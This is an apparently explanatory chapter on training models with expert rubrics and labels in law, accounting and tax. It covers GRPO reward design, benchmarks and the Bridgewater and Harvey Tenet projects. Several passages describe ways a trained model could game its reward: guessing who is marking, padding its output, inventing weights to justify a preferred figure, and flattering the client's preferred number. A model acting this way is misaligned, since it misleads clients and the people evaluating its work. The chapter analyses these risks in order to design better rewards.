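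Settled disputes leave no ruling. Steging and Zbiegień point out that these disputes aren't a random sample, so a model trained only on litigated cases learns from an unrepresentative group. Even a ruling may be weak evidence of what a higher court would have done if the loser had appealed. Most drafting, negotiation and advice never comes before a judge, and the best evidence that a clause is well drafted may be that nobody ever argues about it.

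Steging and Zbiegień tested how much the choice of labels matters by training models to predict European Court of Human Rights rulings on the right to a fair trial. Seven-judge Chambers decide most cases, and a few go on to the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber, which has the final word. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, models trained on Chamber rulings scored −5 at predicting Grand Chamber rulings, while models trained only on Grand Chamber cases scored 19. On Chamber cases, the Chamber-trained models scored 14 and the Grand Chamber-trained models scored 0. Models that used the Chamber judges' individual votes, in any of five ways, scored between −6 and 4 on Grand Chamber cases.

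The test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases and results varied widely between training runs, so these figures can't establish which method is best. But they suggest that labels from ordinary cases may teach a model little about the hardest ones. A dissenting judge's view may also become the law later, as happened when the Supreme Court reversed the rulings in favour of the dredge's owner. Rubrics based on past judgments would therefore need regular updating, and a model trained with them would still tend to undervalue arguments that no court has accepted yet.

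### Two lawyers and one indemnity clause

Suppose the supply contract also says: "The supplier shall indemnify the customer against all losses and claims arising from any breach." Another clause limits each party's liability "in damages" to $1 million. The late deliveries stopped the client's production line and cost her $3 million, but nobody else has made a claim against her. She asks how much she can recover. Assume that she can prove the breach and the loss, and that there is no binding precedent on similar wording.

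Two lawyers each write a rubric, but they disagree about what the contract's indemnity covers. One reads it broadly. She thinks it covers the client's own losses because the clause lists "losses" separately from "claims", and that the $1 million limit doesn't apply because it mentions only damages. Her colleague reads it narrowly. He thinks an indemnity in a contract like this protects the customer against claims by outsiders, and that the broad reading would leave the limit applying to almost nothing.

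| Weight | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | States that the indemnity covers the client's own losses | States that the indemnity covers only outsiders' claims |
| +6 | Notes that the clause lists "losses" separately from "claims" | Notes that the broad reading would make the limit nearly pointless |
| +4 | Advises demanding $3 million | Advises claiming no more than $1 million |
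| −8 | Says that the client can recover at most $1 million | Says that the client can count on $3 million |

The model writes three memos. The first confidently adopts the broad reading and meets all the first lawyer's positive criteria. The second adopts the narrow reading just as confidently. The third sets out both arguments and says a court could go either way, but doesn't advise the client on what to claim. After deductions for faults, the memos score 1.0, −0.4 and 0.3 on the first lawyer's rubric. Their advantages are +1.22, −1.22 and 0, so training on this rubric teaches the model to promise the client $3 million. Training on the second lawyer's rubric teaches it to tell her that she can't get more than $1 million. Neither rubric encourages the memo that says the outcome is uncertain.

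Averaging the two rubrics gives all three memos a score of 0.3, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If each lawyer instead marks half of these tasks, the model may learn to use clues about who is marking, for example by favouring the broad reading whenever the request comes from a customer. That would be good training for writing demand letters, where the lawyer's job is to argue the client's side, but bad training for giving confidential advice.

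A better rubric starts from the client's decision. Suppose the supplier offers $1.5 million to settle, and there is a 40% chance that a court would adopt the broad reading. Going to court is then worth 0.4 × $3 million + 0.6 × $1 million = $1.8 million on average, before legal costs. The client may still prefer the certainty of a settlement. But a model trained on the narrow reading, which most lawyers might well favour here, would wrongly put the offer $500,000 above the most she could win. Both lawyers could accept criteria that reward estimating the chance of each reading, giving reasons for the estimate and using it to assess the offer.

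Court rulings could help train those estimates. If a memo gives the client's chance of winning as p, the reward could be 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses. When the true chance is 40%, an estimate of 40% earns 0.76 on average, while an estimate of 0% earns 0.60. The developer would have to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it would make wins and losses push the estimate equally hard, and the more frequent losses would drive it towards zero. The method would also need many decided disputes about similar clauses, and disputes that settled would be missing from the record.

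## Defining good accounting, audit and tax work

A company's books can balance and still be wrong, even though accounting looks much easier to mark than law. It looks easier because every transaction is entered twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, so the two totals must match, and because a tax return ends in an amount owed. In one task from *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a model has to check how a fictional law firm records costs that it pays on clients' behalf. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found a balance of zero in both the account for these costs and its supporting ledger, and concluded that no amount needed changing. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as an expense when they belonged in that account as an asset, an error that comparing the two balances couldn't reveal.

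### Work with one right answer

APEX-Accounting comes from Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, and Ramp, which sells finance software. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks about ten fictional companies that are closing their books at month-end. Each rubric averages about 14 criteria, all about the final answer. Of the nine models that Benchek's team tested in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria, 56.4%. Every model attempted every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of tasks completely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6% right all eight times. These scores probably understate how well the models handle ordinary bookkeeping, because the team started with 599 tasks, found that leading models did well on them, and kept only the hardest companies.

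Three experts marked 1,687 of the criteria and reached a kappa of 0.857, far above the 0.589 on PRBench's law and finance tasks. Independent accountants who redid 20 of the tasks differed from the official answers on only 3 of 276 criteria. Agreement was probably this high mainly because Benchek's team designed the tasks to have "a single defensible answer", removed 24 tasks in which the model should have asked a question or refused, and left out tax and audit.

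Even these tasks require some professional judgement. Claude Fable 5 released a restricted $15,000 donation because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. Reasoning errors like this made up 59% to 79% of the failures the team classified for the three best models.

Tax calculation suits automatic marking even better. For *TaxCalcBench* (2025), human experts invented taxpayers and a conventional tax program verified their returns, so software can compare a model's return with the right one line by line. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the benchmark's 51 returns. GPT-6 got 38% of them entirely right, or 66% when it could search the web. With search it got 88.6% of individual cells right, but a return counts as entirely right only if every cell is correct.

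The results improved greatly when GPT-6 translated the tax forms into a program instead of filling them in. The team ran the program on a separate set of sample returns and had the model rewrite any function that produced a wrong cell. The finished program got every test return right. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 64% with web search to 85% with this method, and to 95% with a simpler form of repair. These comparisons are a little inexact, since the scores for direct answers come in steps of 2 points and those for programs in steps of 2.5, which suggests that they cover different numbers of returns. A firm with a correct program doesn't need an expert to check the arithmetic, but it still needs one to decide beforehand whether a payment was a business expense.

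### Estimates that the standards leave open

Accountants also have to estimate amounts for things that haven't happened yet. A provision is a liability whose timing or amount is uncertain, such as the cost of losing a lawsuit. Most countries outside the United States use or permit IFRS, the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The IASB's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* describes estimates as "an essential part of the preparation of financial statements". It leaves them to the judgement of the company's management, informed by past experience and sometimes by independent experts.

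In the standard's warranty example, a company would pay 1 million for repairs if every product it sold had minor defects, and 4 million if every product had major defects. It expects minor defects in 20% of its products and major defects in 5%, so it records 0.20 × 1 million + 0.05 × 4 million = 400,000. A program can check the arithmetic but not the 5% estimate. Another accountant who expected major defects in 8% of products would record 520,000, or 30% more.

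The answer can also depend on the country. Under IAS 37, a loss is "probable" if it is more likely than not. US rules define the word as "likely", and Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* notes that they give no numerical threshold. A company with a 55% chance of losing a lawsuit would normally have to record a provision under IFRS, while an American company might reasonably decide that 55% isn't high enough. A task that doesn't name the accounting framework is therefore missing context.

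Other parts of the accounts also depend on judgment. Suppose a builder will earn a bonus if it finishes early. IFRS 15, the revenue standard, lets the builder count the bonus in advance only to the extent that a significant reversal later is highly unlikely, so somebody has to judge how likely a reversal is. IAS 36, the impairment standard, requires a company to write down an asset that is worth less than its value in the books, and one accepted measure of worth is the present value of the cash the asset will generate. A factory that earns $10 million a year indefinitely is worth $125 million at a discount rate of 8% and $111 million at 9%. If the books show it at $120 million, the company reports a loss of about $9 million at the 9% rate and no loss at 8%.

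Materiality determines which errors matter. Under IFRS, information is material if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. Many accountants start from 5% of profit, but staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone, because a small error can turn a loss into a profit. A rubric that penalises only errors above 5% would miss such an error.

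Tax positions have an explicit scale of confidence. In the United States, a preparer can generally sign a return that takes a position with "substantial authority", which practitioners often put at about a 40% chance of success. If the return discloses the position, a "reasonable basis", or roughly a 20% chance, is usually enough. The test for a company's accounts is stricter: the company can record the tax benefit only if the position would more likely than not survive an examination, and then only the largest amount it has a more than 50% chance of keeping. Suppose a position passes that test, and the company has a 30% chance of keeping $100,000, a 25% chance of keeping $60,000 and a 45% chance of keeping $20,000. It records $60,000, because it has a 55% chance of keeping at least that much.

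A deduction with a 45% chance of success can be acceptable on the tax return even though its benefit cannot be recognized in the accounts. If one expert labels it "acceptable" and another "unacceptable", they may simply have been judging different documents.

### How far professionals differ

Experiments and inspections both show accountants reaching different conclusions, but not always because of judgement. In *An Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgements* (1974), Robert Ashton had 63 auditors rate the strength of a company's payroll controls in 32 short cases. The average correlation between two auditors' ratings was 0.70. When the auditors rated the cases again some weeks later, their new ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with their old ones. Dividing 0.70 by 0.81 gives about 0.86, a rough estimate of the correlation between their settled views, so a good part of the disagreement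 came from individual auditors being inconsistent. However, correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness, so if one auditor always rated controls one point lower than another, their ratings would still correlate perfectly.

Tax preparers have done worse. In 1998 *Money* magazine gave one fictional family's finances to 46 tax professionals and got 46 different answers, from $34,240 to $68,912. The professional who set the test conceded that his own figure wasn't the only correct one. Some of the spread may therefore reflect ambiguity in the law, but ambiguity is unlikely to explain a twofold difference.

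Errors were easier to identify in a 2014 test by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators posed as taxpayers and visited 19 preparers with one of two simple sets of facts. Only two preparers calculated the right refund. The other 17 were off by amounts ranging from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. Preparers commonly left out cash tips or other income that no employer had reported. Nineteen visits are too few to establish an error rate for the profession, but the results suggest that a project shouldn't treat a preparer's finished return as a correct label until somebody has checked it.

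Inspection results are one marker of audit quality. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year. It lists an audit in Part I.A of its report if the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) gives combined deficiency rates for the Big Four firms of 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. The latest combined rate, for 2025, is 8%. For that year, Ho and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) gives rates of 5% each for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG.

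Rates are much higher outside the largest firms. The PCAOB put the 2024 figure for all the firms it inspected at 39%, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits that inspectors chose in 2025.

A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't done enough to find out whether the company's accounts were correct. The accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rates don't represent all audits. The rates also don't measure agreement between equals, since the inspector's view prevails.

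The inspectors' standard may also have changed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient after the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps the inspection process confidential, and better audits could account for at least some of the fall. A developer who trained a model on inspection findings would have the same difficulty telling whether the standard had changed. If it did become more lenient, the model would learn from the 2023 findings that certain evidence is insufficient, and from the 2025 findings that the same evidence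 is enough.

### The PwC and Harvey tax model

PwC was early to use its own accountants' feedback to train a model. PwC (2023) announced an alliance with OpenAI and Harvey to build models for tax, law and human resources. PwC UK (2024) made the first tax assistant available to its 2,300 tax professionals in February 2024. According to a flyer for PwC's *Tax AI Assistant*, more than 100 tax specialists trained and tested the data.

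Harvey (2024) reports that the team gathered hundreds of thousands of tax documents from more than ten jurisdictions. Tax experts wrote answers and guidance, which Harvey used to adjust the dataset and the model. The experts then worked with Harvey's engineers to improve the outputs. For the final test, PwC's experts wrote realistic questions and compared the assistant's answers with those of other AI products, without knowing which product had written each answer. They preferred the assistant's answers 91% of the time.

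The margin is large, but we can't tell how much of it came from the feedback. The assistant could also search and cite a curated library, and a competing product with the same library might have closed much of the gap. PwC's experts also helped train the assistant, wrote the questions and judged the answers. Even with the product names hidden, they might still have preferred answers written in PwC's style.

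The assistant is still on sale, and in April PwC (2026) was marketing a version trained on Emirati and Saudi legislation. The firm has adopted general-purpose models on a much larger scale. PwC (2026) announced in May that it would roll out Anthropic's Claude tools, starting with its American teams, and train 30,000 staff to use them. It is also building finance agents with OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI to Test Agentic AI Finance Tools In-House With PwC's Help*, the two companies are starting with procurement and will move on to OpenAI's tax work and month-end accounts later.

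PwC (2026) says finance staff on that project supervise the agents, help write the agents' policies and guardrails, and remain accountable for judgement. KPMG (2026) has put Claude inside its tax platform, alongside its own tools and client data. Both firms seem to be putting more of their expertise into instructions and documents that a general model reads, and perhaps less into training their own models. This makes sense for tax, because a firm can replace a document on the day the law changes.

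### A lawsuit that could cost 2 or 5 million

Suppose the buyer of a faulty machine is suing the manufacturer, whose lawyers expect to lose. Similar claims have settled for about $2 million, but a damages expert who examined this one puts the cost at $5 million. An accountant could defend recording an amount near either figure, depending on whether she trusts the settlements or the expert.

In this case there is evidence on both sides, and someone has to weigh it. If there were no reason to favour any amount in the range, the standards would determine the figure, though they differ on what it should be. The IASB prescribes the mid-point, $3.5 million. Under US rules, the company records the minimum, $2 million, as Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* explains. If the manufacturer had already offered $3 million to settle, the US figure would normally rise to $3 million,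 because an offer generally sets a floor, according to PwC's *Issues and Solutions for Pharmaceutical and Life Sciences*.

A model working under IFRS writes four answers. The table shows each answer's GRPO advantage under three possible rewards. The first reward gives 1 point for matching an accountant's figure of $3.5 million. The second gives 1 point for any figure from $2 million to $5 million. The third gives 1 point for citing both pieces of evidence, explaining how much weight each deserves, and deriving the figure from those weights.

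| Answer | Matching $3.5 million | Falling in the range | Documented reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 million, with no explanation | +1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| $2.75 million, with three-quarters of the weight on the settlements and reasons for it | −0.58 | 0 | +1 |
| $4 million, with two-thirds of the weight on the expert's report and reasons for it | −0.58 | 0 | +1 |
| $2 million, because a higher figure would wipe out this year's profit | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

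Rewarding the model for matching an accountant's figure trains it to guess what she wrote. If she tends to split the difference, so will the model, even when one piece of evidence is much stronger. With several accountants, the model's best answer also depends on the reward formula. If five of them write 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million, and the reward is for exactly matching one of them chosen at random, the answer with the highest average reward is 2 million. With a penalty proportional to the distance from the chosen figure, the best answer is 3 million, and with a penalty on the squared distance, it is 3.2 million. By choosing the formula, the developer would settle an accounting question that the accountants left open.

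Rewarding any figure in the range avoids false precision, but it teaches the model nothing in this group, because the answer that protects the year's profit scores as well as the careful ones. The reward would discourage figures outside the range, such as $1 million or $8 million. The model will tend to move toward the middle when it isn't sure where the range ends, because that is the safest guess. Once it is sure, it can give the client whichever end she prefers without losing any reward.

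Rewarding documented reasoning favours the two answers that an auditor could follow and challenge. But the model may learn to pick a figure first and then find weights to justify it. A developer can test for this by giving the model the same file twice, once with a note that management hopes to record $2 million and once with a note that says $5 million. If the estimate moves with the note, the documented reasoning isn't producing the number. A developer could sensibly combine the rewards by giving no credit for a figure outside the range, giving credit for the reasoning when the figure is inside it, and deducting for any movement between the two versions.

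American auditors already work in a similar way. If a company's estimate is outside the range that the evidence supports, the auditor treats the difference between it and the nearest reasonable figure as a misstatement. The auditor must also consider whether estimates that are each reasonable all lean in the same direction. If a company had ten lawsuits like this one and always chose the bottom of the range, it would record $20 million instead of the $35 million given by the mid-points, yet each estimate would pass the range test. A project should therefore check a model's estimates in batches as well as one at a time.

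Under IAS 37, management estimates the range of 2 to 5 million, and its bonus may depend on the year's profit. The company also pays the auditor who reviews the estimate, just as the taxpayer pays the preparer who decides whether an argument has substantial authority. Management may have an incentive to set the provision too high as well as too low. The IASB specifically warns against excessive provisions, which a company can build up in a good year and release in a bad one.

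Experts who have spent their careers serving companies may bring these leanings to a rubric without noticing. Adding more of them wouldn't correct a shared bias. A project could instead include people who have worked for tax authorities, investors or claimants, and record who set each range. If former tax inspectors consistently set higher ranges than corporate advisers, the developer at least knows whose standard the model is learning.

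## Training on the signal: two projects worked through

Bridgewater, a hedge fund, wanted a model that could apply its own investors' standard to pick out the documents they would want to read. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) describes how the fund trained one with Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In August 2026, Harvey presented Tenet, a model trained to carry out long pieces of legal work. The two projects needed very different things from their experts, mostly labels at Bridgewater and rubrics at Harvey.

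### Six sorting tasks at Bridgewater

The project covered six routine tasks. In three, the model decides whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional, a central bank document to the direction of interest rates, or a research document to an investor's question. In the other three, it separates new content from boilerplate in research reports, other documents and emails. The headline scores average all six tasks, so half of each score depends on finding boilerplate, which probably takes less investment judgement than deciding what is relevant.

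The investors find these decisions easy but have trouble explaining them. One *Financial Times* article, about Donald Trump's insistence that Greenland is his, counts as irrelevant to American markets, while another, about a fall in share prices after he threatened China with new tariffs, counts as relevant. Both touch on geopolitics and finance, so a rule such as "include geopolitical news that could affect markets" wouldn't reliably separate them.

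Su's team first tried giving existing models better instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed with the investors 48.5% of the time when the prompt only stated each task, and 78.2% of the time with instructions written by Bridgewater's experts. The four other models in the test gained between 24 and 32 percentage points. Models did better when the question let them call an article "relevant but uninteresting". An article about a small company's stock market listing, for example, is clearly about finance but matters little to a fund that bets on whole economies. Automatic methods for improving the prompts added nothing further.

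The investors wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would trust a system in their daily work. Written instructions had brought GPT-5.5 within two points of that target before any training began.

### Sending only the disputed examples to experts

Su's team bought labels for its training documents from vendors whose annotators were not investment experts. Models trained on these labels performed poorly, and when the team read the models' reasoning, it found that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team used a model to choose what they would see:

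1. Train a model on the non-experts' labels.
2. Run that model on the same documents.
3. Send the investors each document where the model's answer differs from its training label.
4. Correct the labels and use the cleaned set for the final training.

Using a model to check the labels it has just learned can work because a model usually learns patterns across many documents before it memorises exceptions. Suppose annotators mark 95 articles about interest rates as relevant and five very similar ones as irrelevant. The model will probably classify all 100 as relevant, so the five whose labels differ from its predictions go to the investors for review. Some of those labels will be mistakes, and others will be real exceptions, where an investor's opinion is especially useful. Training for too long would spoil the check, because the model would memorise all 100 labels and its predictions would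 match every one.

The method's main weakness is that it misses mistakes annotators make consistently. If they mark every small listing as interesting, the model learns to do the same, and no investor sees the error.

A later Bridgewater project shows how much a machine check can miss. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, cleaned 2,500 examples for training models to write database queries. OpenAI's o3 model and human experts both reviewed the examples. When o3 flagged an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it caught only 24.5% of the errors that the experts flagged. o3 had not trained on the examples, so this check differed from Su's, which may have caught more or fewer errors.

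Those rates would leave most of the errors in place. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong. The model would send about 540 documents to the experts, who would correct 490 labels and leave 1,510 wrong ones. The experts would read only about 5% of the documents, but the error rate would fall only from 20% to 15%. A project team can detect this cheaply by adding a random sample of undisputed documents to the experts' pile. In this example, a sample of 200 would contain about 32 wrong labels, so the team would know it needed more expert review.

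Correcting labels can be worth the effort. Zhu's team trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Alibaba model that Su's team also used, once on the original database examples and once on the corrected ones. Training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 12% to 16% on three tests. But the experts had reviewed every example, and more than half of the original answers contained errors. Correcting only the disputed examples in a cleaner dataset would probably help less.

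### The training recipe

Once the investors had corrected the labels, a program could check the model's answers against them, so the project didn't need a judge. Su's team trained Qwen3-235B with GRPO on Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service. This standard method improved the model greatly but left it below 80%. The team then made three changes to the method.

The first was the order of the tasks. The team compared training on one task after another, mixing all six in every batch, and alternating between tasks, with only one task in each batch. Alternating worked best. It isn't obvious why it beat mixing by so much, since both methods can train the model on the same examples.

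The second change limited how much any one token could count. The answers used in an update may come from a slightly older version of the model, so the standard formula multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio:

r = token's probability under the current model / its probability when the model wrote it

If a token's probability has risen from 2% to 6%, r is 3 and the token counts three times as much as usual. A few such tokens can dominate an update. The replacement, called CISPO, caps the ratio. With an upper limit of 1.3, for example, the token would count 1.3 times as much as usual. Su's team used different settings for the upper and lower limits.

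The third change was to the penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. If the reference is the original base model, the penalty also discourages what the model has correctly learned. So every 20 steps, the team replaced the reference with the current version if that version's accuracy on a separate validation set had reached a new high. Su's team calls this on-policy distillation, because the model in training writes the answers and the reference acts as a teacher by supplying its own probabilities for them.

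Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own version of the report, gives the gain from each change. The last column below shows the final accuracy of 84.7% minus each gain. It gives ranges because the gains could be either percentage points or proportions.

| Part of the recipe | Alternative | Gain over the alternative | Approximate accuracy without it |
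|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating between tasks | Mixing all six tasks in each batch | 12.1% | 73–76% |
| CISPO with separate limits | Standard importance-sampling formula | 10.1% | 75–77% |
| Updating the teacher | Keeping the base model as teacher | 3.1% | 82% |

Without either of the first two changes, the trained model would probably have scored below GPT-5.5 with good instructions. A company with the same labels and less skilled engineers could easily have concluded that training on its experts' judgement wasn't worth the money.

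### What 84.7% accuracy means

The final model agreed with the investors on 84.7% of held-out examples, averaged across the tasks, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5, the best frontier model in the test. The final model therefore made 29.8% fewer errors, with an error rate of 15.3% compared with 21.8%. It is also smaller and cost 13.8 times less to run per task.

That saving excludes the cost of building the model. If GPT-5.5 cost 2 cents a document and the project cost $200,000 in training and investors' time, Bridgewater would need to process about 11 million documents to recover the money through cheaper processing. A large fund may well process that many, but a small one would need the extra accuracy to justify the expense.

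Training added much less accuracy than the written instructions had. The instructions raised GPT-5.5's score by 29.7 points, and the trained model scored another 6.5 points higher. Su and colleagues argue that training captures intuitions that experts can't put into words. Such intuitions could explain some of the 6.5 points, but the model may also have learned simpler things, such as where a particular bank puts the disclaimers in its reports.

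"Accuracy" here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors. A fund that buys shares in small companies would want to read about the small listing and might count Bridgewater's preferred answer as a mistake. Agreement also doesn't show that the chosen documents lead to better investments. Bridgewater AIA Labs doesn't report how often its investors agree with one another. If two of them agree on 88% of documents, a model at 84.7% is nearly as good as a second investor, but if they agree on 98%, the model still makes many clear mistakes.

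The two companies chose the tasks and ran the tests themselves. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* cautions that this isn't an independent comparison, because both have an interest in selling their products. Su's team says other internal tasks show a similar pattern, but published results for only these six.

### Harvey's invented client files

For Tenet, Harvey needed feedback on work that can run to many pages. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes how the company trained Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with help from Fireworks, which sells training infrastructure. Harvey used about 1,750 training environments in the same format as its benchmark, LAB. Each pairs a client file with a rubric of about 50 criteria, or about 87,500 criteria in total.

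The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that lawyers invented disputes and case files for the project, then graded how well models reasoned through them. Some of the lawyers worked for Harvey, and others came through suppliers such as Mercor and Snorkel. According to Harvey, experts also reviewed and repaired machine-generated material. The training data combined this work with synthetic data and public legal documents. Harvey doesn't give the proportions or say how many hours the lawyers spent.

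Harvey says it used no customer data in any of this training. Inventing the files avoids the confidentiality problem that keeps legal software companies from learning freely from their clients' work. It also helps the rubric's author, who knows which problems she has planted. But the model practises only on problems that someone thought to plant, and a real client file may contain one that nobody expected.

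The files may not be exclusive to Harvey. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* counts 1,749 public tasks in the benchmark, which anyone can download under a permissive licence. The number of training environments is almost the same, but Harvey doesn't say whether the two sets are the same.

### Turning a finished memo into a reward

Harvey compared several candidate judges with larger frontier models and chose Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, as the best combination of quality and efficiency, though Harvey doesn't publish the comparison. K2.6 is poor at the legal work itself, completing none of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's version of LAB, according to Moonshot's website, Kimi. It can still be useful as a judge because the rubric contains the answers. Checking whether a memo says that a licence stops being exclusive is much easier than finding the clause in a large file and working out what it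 means.

As a formula, Tenet's reward is:

reward = a × (share of criteria met) + b × (number of legal issues solved) + a bonus if every criterion is met

Harvey doesn't give the weights or say when an issue counts as solved, and how "solved" is defined can change which memo scores highest. Suppose a task has ten issues with five criteria each. In the table below, a memo earns up to 0.5 points for the share of criteria it meets, 0.05 for each issue it solves, and a bonus of 0.2 if it is perfect.

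| Memo | Criteria met | Reward if solving an issue takes all five criteria | Reward if four are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every issue, but misses one criterion on five of them | 45 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Overlooks one issue completely | 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Meets every criterion | 50 of 50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The strict definition favours the memo that overlooks an issue. A partner would probably prefer the other memo, because she can fill in missing details more easily than she can notice a missing issue. But the strict definition fits Harvey's all-pass standard better, because it encourages the model to finish each issue.

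Training compares eight attempts at the same task and, like GRPO, scales small gaps in reward up to the size of large ones, which is risky when attempts nearly tie. If four attempts meet 45 criteria and four meet 44, their advantages are about +1 and −1. But if the judge gets 2% of its verdicts wrong, each attempt's total is typically off by about one criterion, so the one-criterion difference may be just a marking error.

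Harvey's answer is to judge near-tied groups again. If it averaged three rounds of verdicts and the mistakes were independent, the typical error would fall from about 1 criterion to 0.6. Re-judging can't correct mistakes that recur in every round. Some projects described earlier discarded disputed answers or criteria, but re-judging seems better here than discarding attempts. An attempt can take hundreds of thousands of tokens to produce, and judging it again takes far less compute than producing another.

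Harvey also included a small term that favours the shorter of two similar attempts, and rewarded attempts that reached the same quality with fewer tokens. Long rubrics encourage a model to pad its work, and both measures counter this.

### Two months on 150 processors

Each update used eight attempts at each of eight tasks. One pass of training took 150 updates and more than 10,000 attempts, for which the judge gave over half a million verdicts, not counting any re-judging. At an hour per attempt, a lawyer would need about five years of full-time work to mark them all.

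Some attempts run to more than 1,000 turns, in which the model searches the file, reads documents and drafts. Waiting for the slowest attempt would leave expensive processors idle, so Harvey kept starting new attempts while the model was still learning from earlier ones. The attempts therefore came from slightly older versions of the model, which again makes the ratio r important. Small differences in r compound over such long outputs. If r is 1.0001 for every token, multiplying the ratios across 100,000 tokens gives the whole attempt a weight of about 22,000. Harvey used group-sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which averages the ratios across the attempt and so keeps the weight at 1.0001. Harvey also limited how outdated an attempt could be and ignored tokens with very high ratios.

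The same kind of discrepancy arises when the software that runs a model and the software that trains it calculate slightly different probabilities. Fireworks warns that this mismatch can make the reward collapse partway through a training run. K3 is especially sensitive because it sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones it uses. Harvey recorded which subnetworks each token went through and used the same ones during training. Fireworks also designed its training and running software to do the arithmetic the same way.

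Harvey used a technique called LoRA, which left K3's original parameters unchanged and trained a much smaller set of added ones. For a table of 7,000 by 7,000 parameters, additions of the size Harvey used would contain about 900,000 parameters, 1.8% of the 49 million in the table. Training still took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 processors. If they ran continuously, they used roughly 220,000 processor-hours, which would cost $1.1 million at an assumed $5 an hour.

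The lawyers may have cost a similar amount. At the $125 an hour that Yang's team used for freelance lawyers, two hours per environment would cost about $440,000 and ten hours would cost $2.2 million. These estimates are rough because Harvey discloses neither cost and machines generated some of the material.

### How much Tenet improved

| Test | Type of work | Base K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, held-out tasks | Long legal tasks, all-pass rate | 10.8% | 19.7% |
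| LAB: Contracts, held-out tasks | Drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts, all-pass rate | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX-Agents, corporate law | Long tasks in a simulated workplace | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench | Marking up contracts over several rounds of negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard questions | Professional questions in law and finance | 36.0% | 36.8% |

Tenet's gain over K3 on LAB is large but uncertain. According to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the held-out set has 120 tasks, so Tenet completed about 24 and K3 about 13. If these were separate random samples of tasks, the true gain could plausibly be from about 0 to 18 points. A task-by-task comparison would probably narrow the range. The set-ups also differed a little. Harvey took K3's score from Vals AI, an independent tester, but ran Tenet's test itself and gave Tenet an extra tool for declaring its work finished.

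The contracts result shows very little. That set has only 50 held-out tasks, so a two-point gain means Tenet completed about one more task.

On APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark, more than half of Tenet's apparent gain over K3 came from the software around the model. Mercor's published score for K3 is 58.8%, but K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in the same set-up as Tenet. The like-for-like gain is therefore 6.5 points, not 15.2. Tenet hadn't seen the tasks in training, but the benchmark wasn't entirely independent of Tenet, because Mercor developed it with Harvey and also supplied expert data for Tenet.

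An earlier project suggests that this kind of gain can be repeated. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks doubled an open model's score on Mercor's benchmark. Another company, Applied Compute, then trained a model on almost 2,000 tasks and took first place in the corporate law ranking. Mercor sells such data, so it has an interest in this result, but between 1,000 and 2,000 detailed tasks seem to be enough to change how a model works.

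Redline Bench is better evidence that Tenet's training transfers to new work. The legal company Crosby designed the tasks, and Harvey ran Tenet on them with Crosby's standard software. Tenet's 6.2-point gain is therefore unlikely to come from familiarity with Harvey's format.

Tenet's gain of 0.8 points on PRBench's 250 hard questions was not statistically significant. These questions test whether a model knows professional rules and can apply them, without having to search a client's file. Tenet seems to have learned mainly how to work through a file thoroughly. Harvey's own analysis supports this, since it attributes the gains on LAB to more detailed answers and better citations. Both are valuable to a client, but they don't show that Tenet became better at deciding a disputed point of law.

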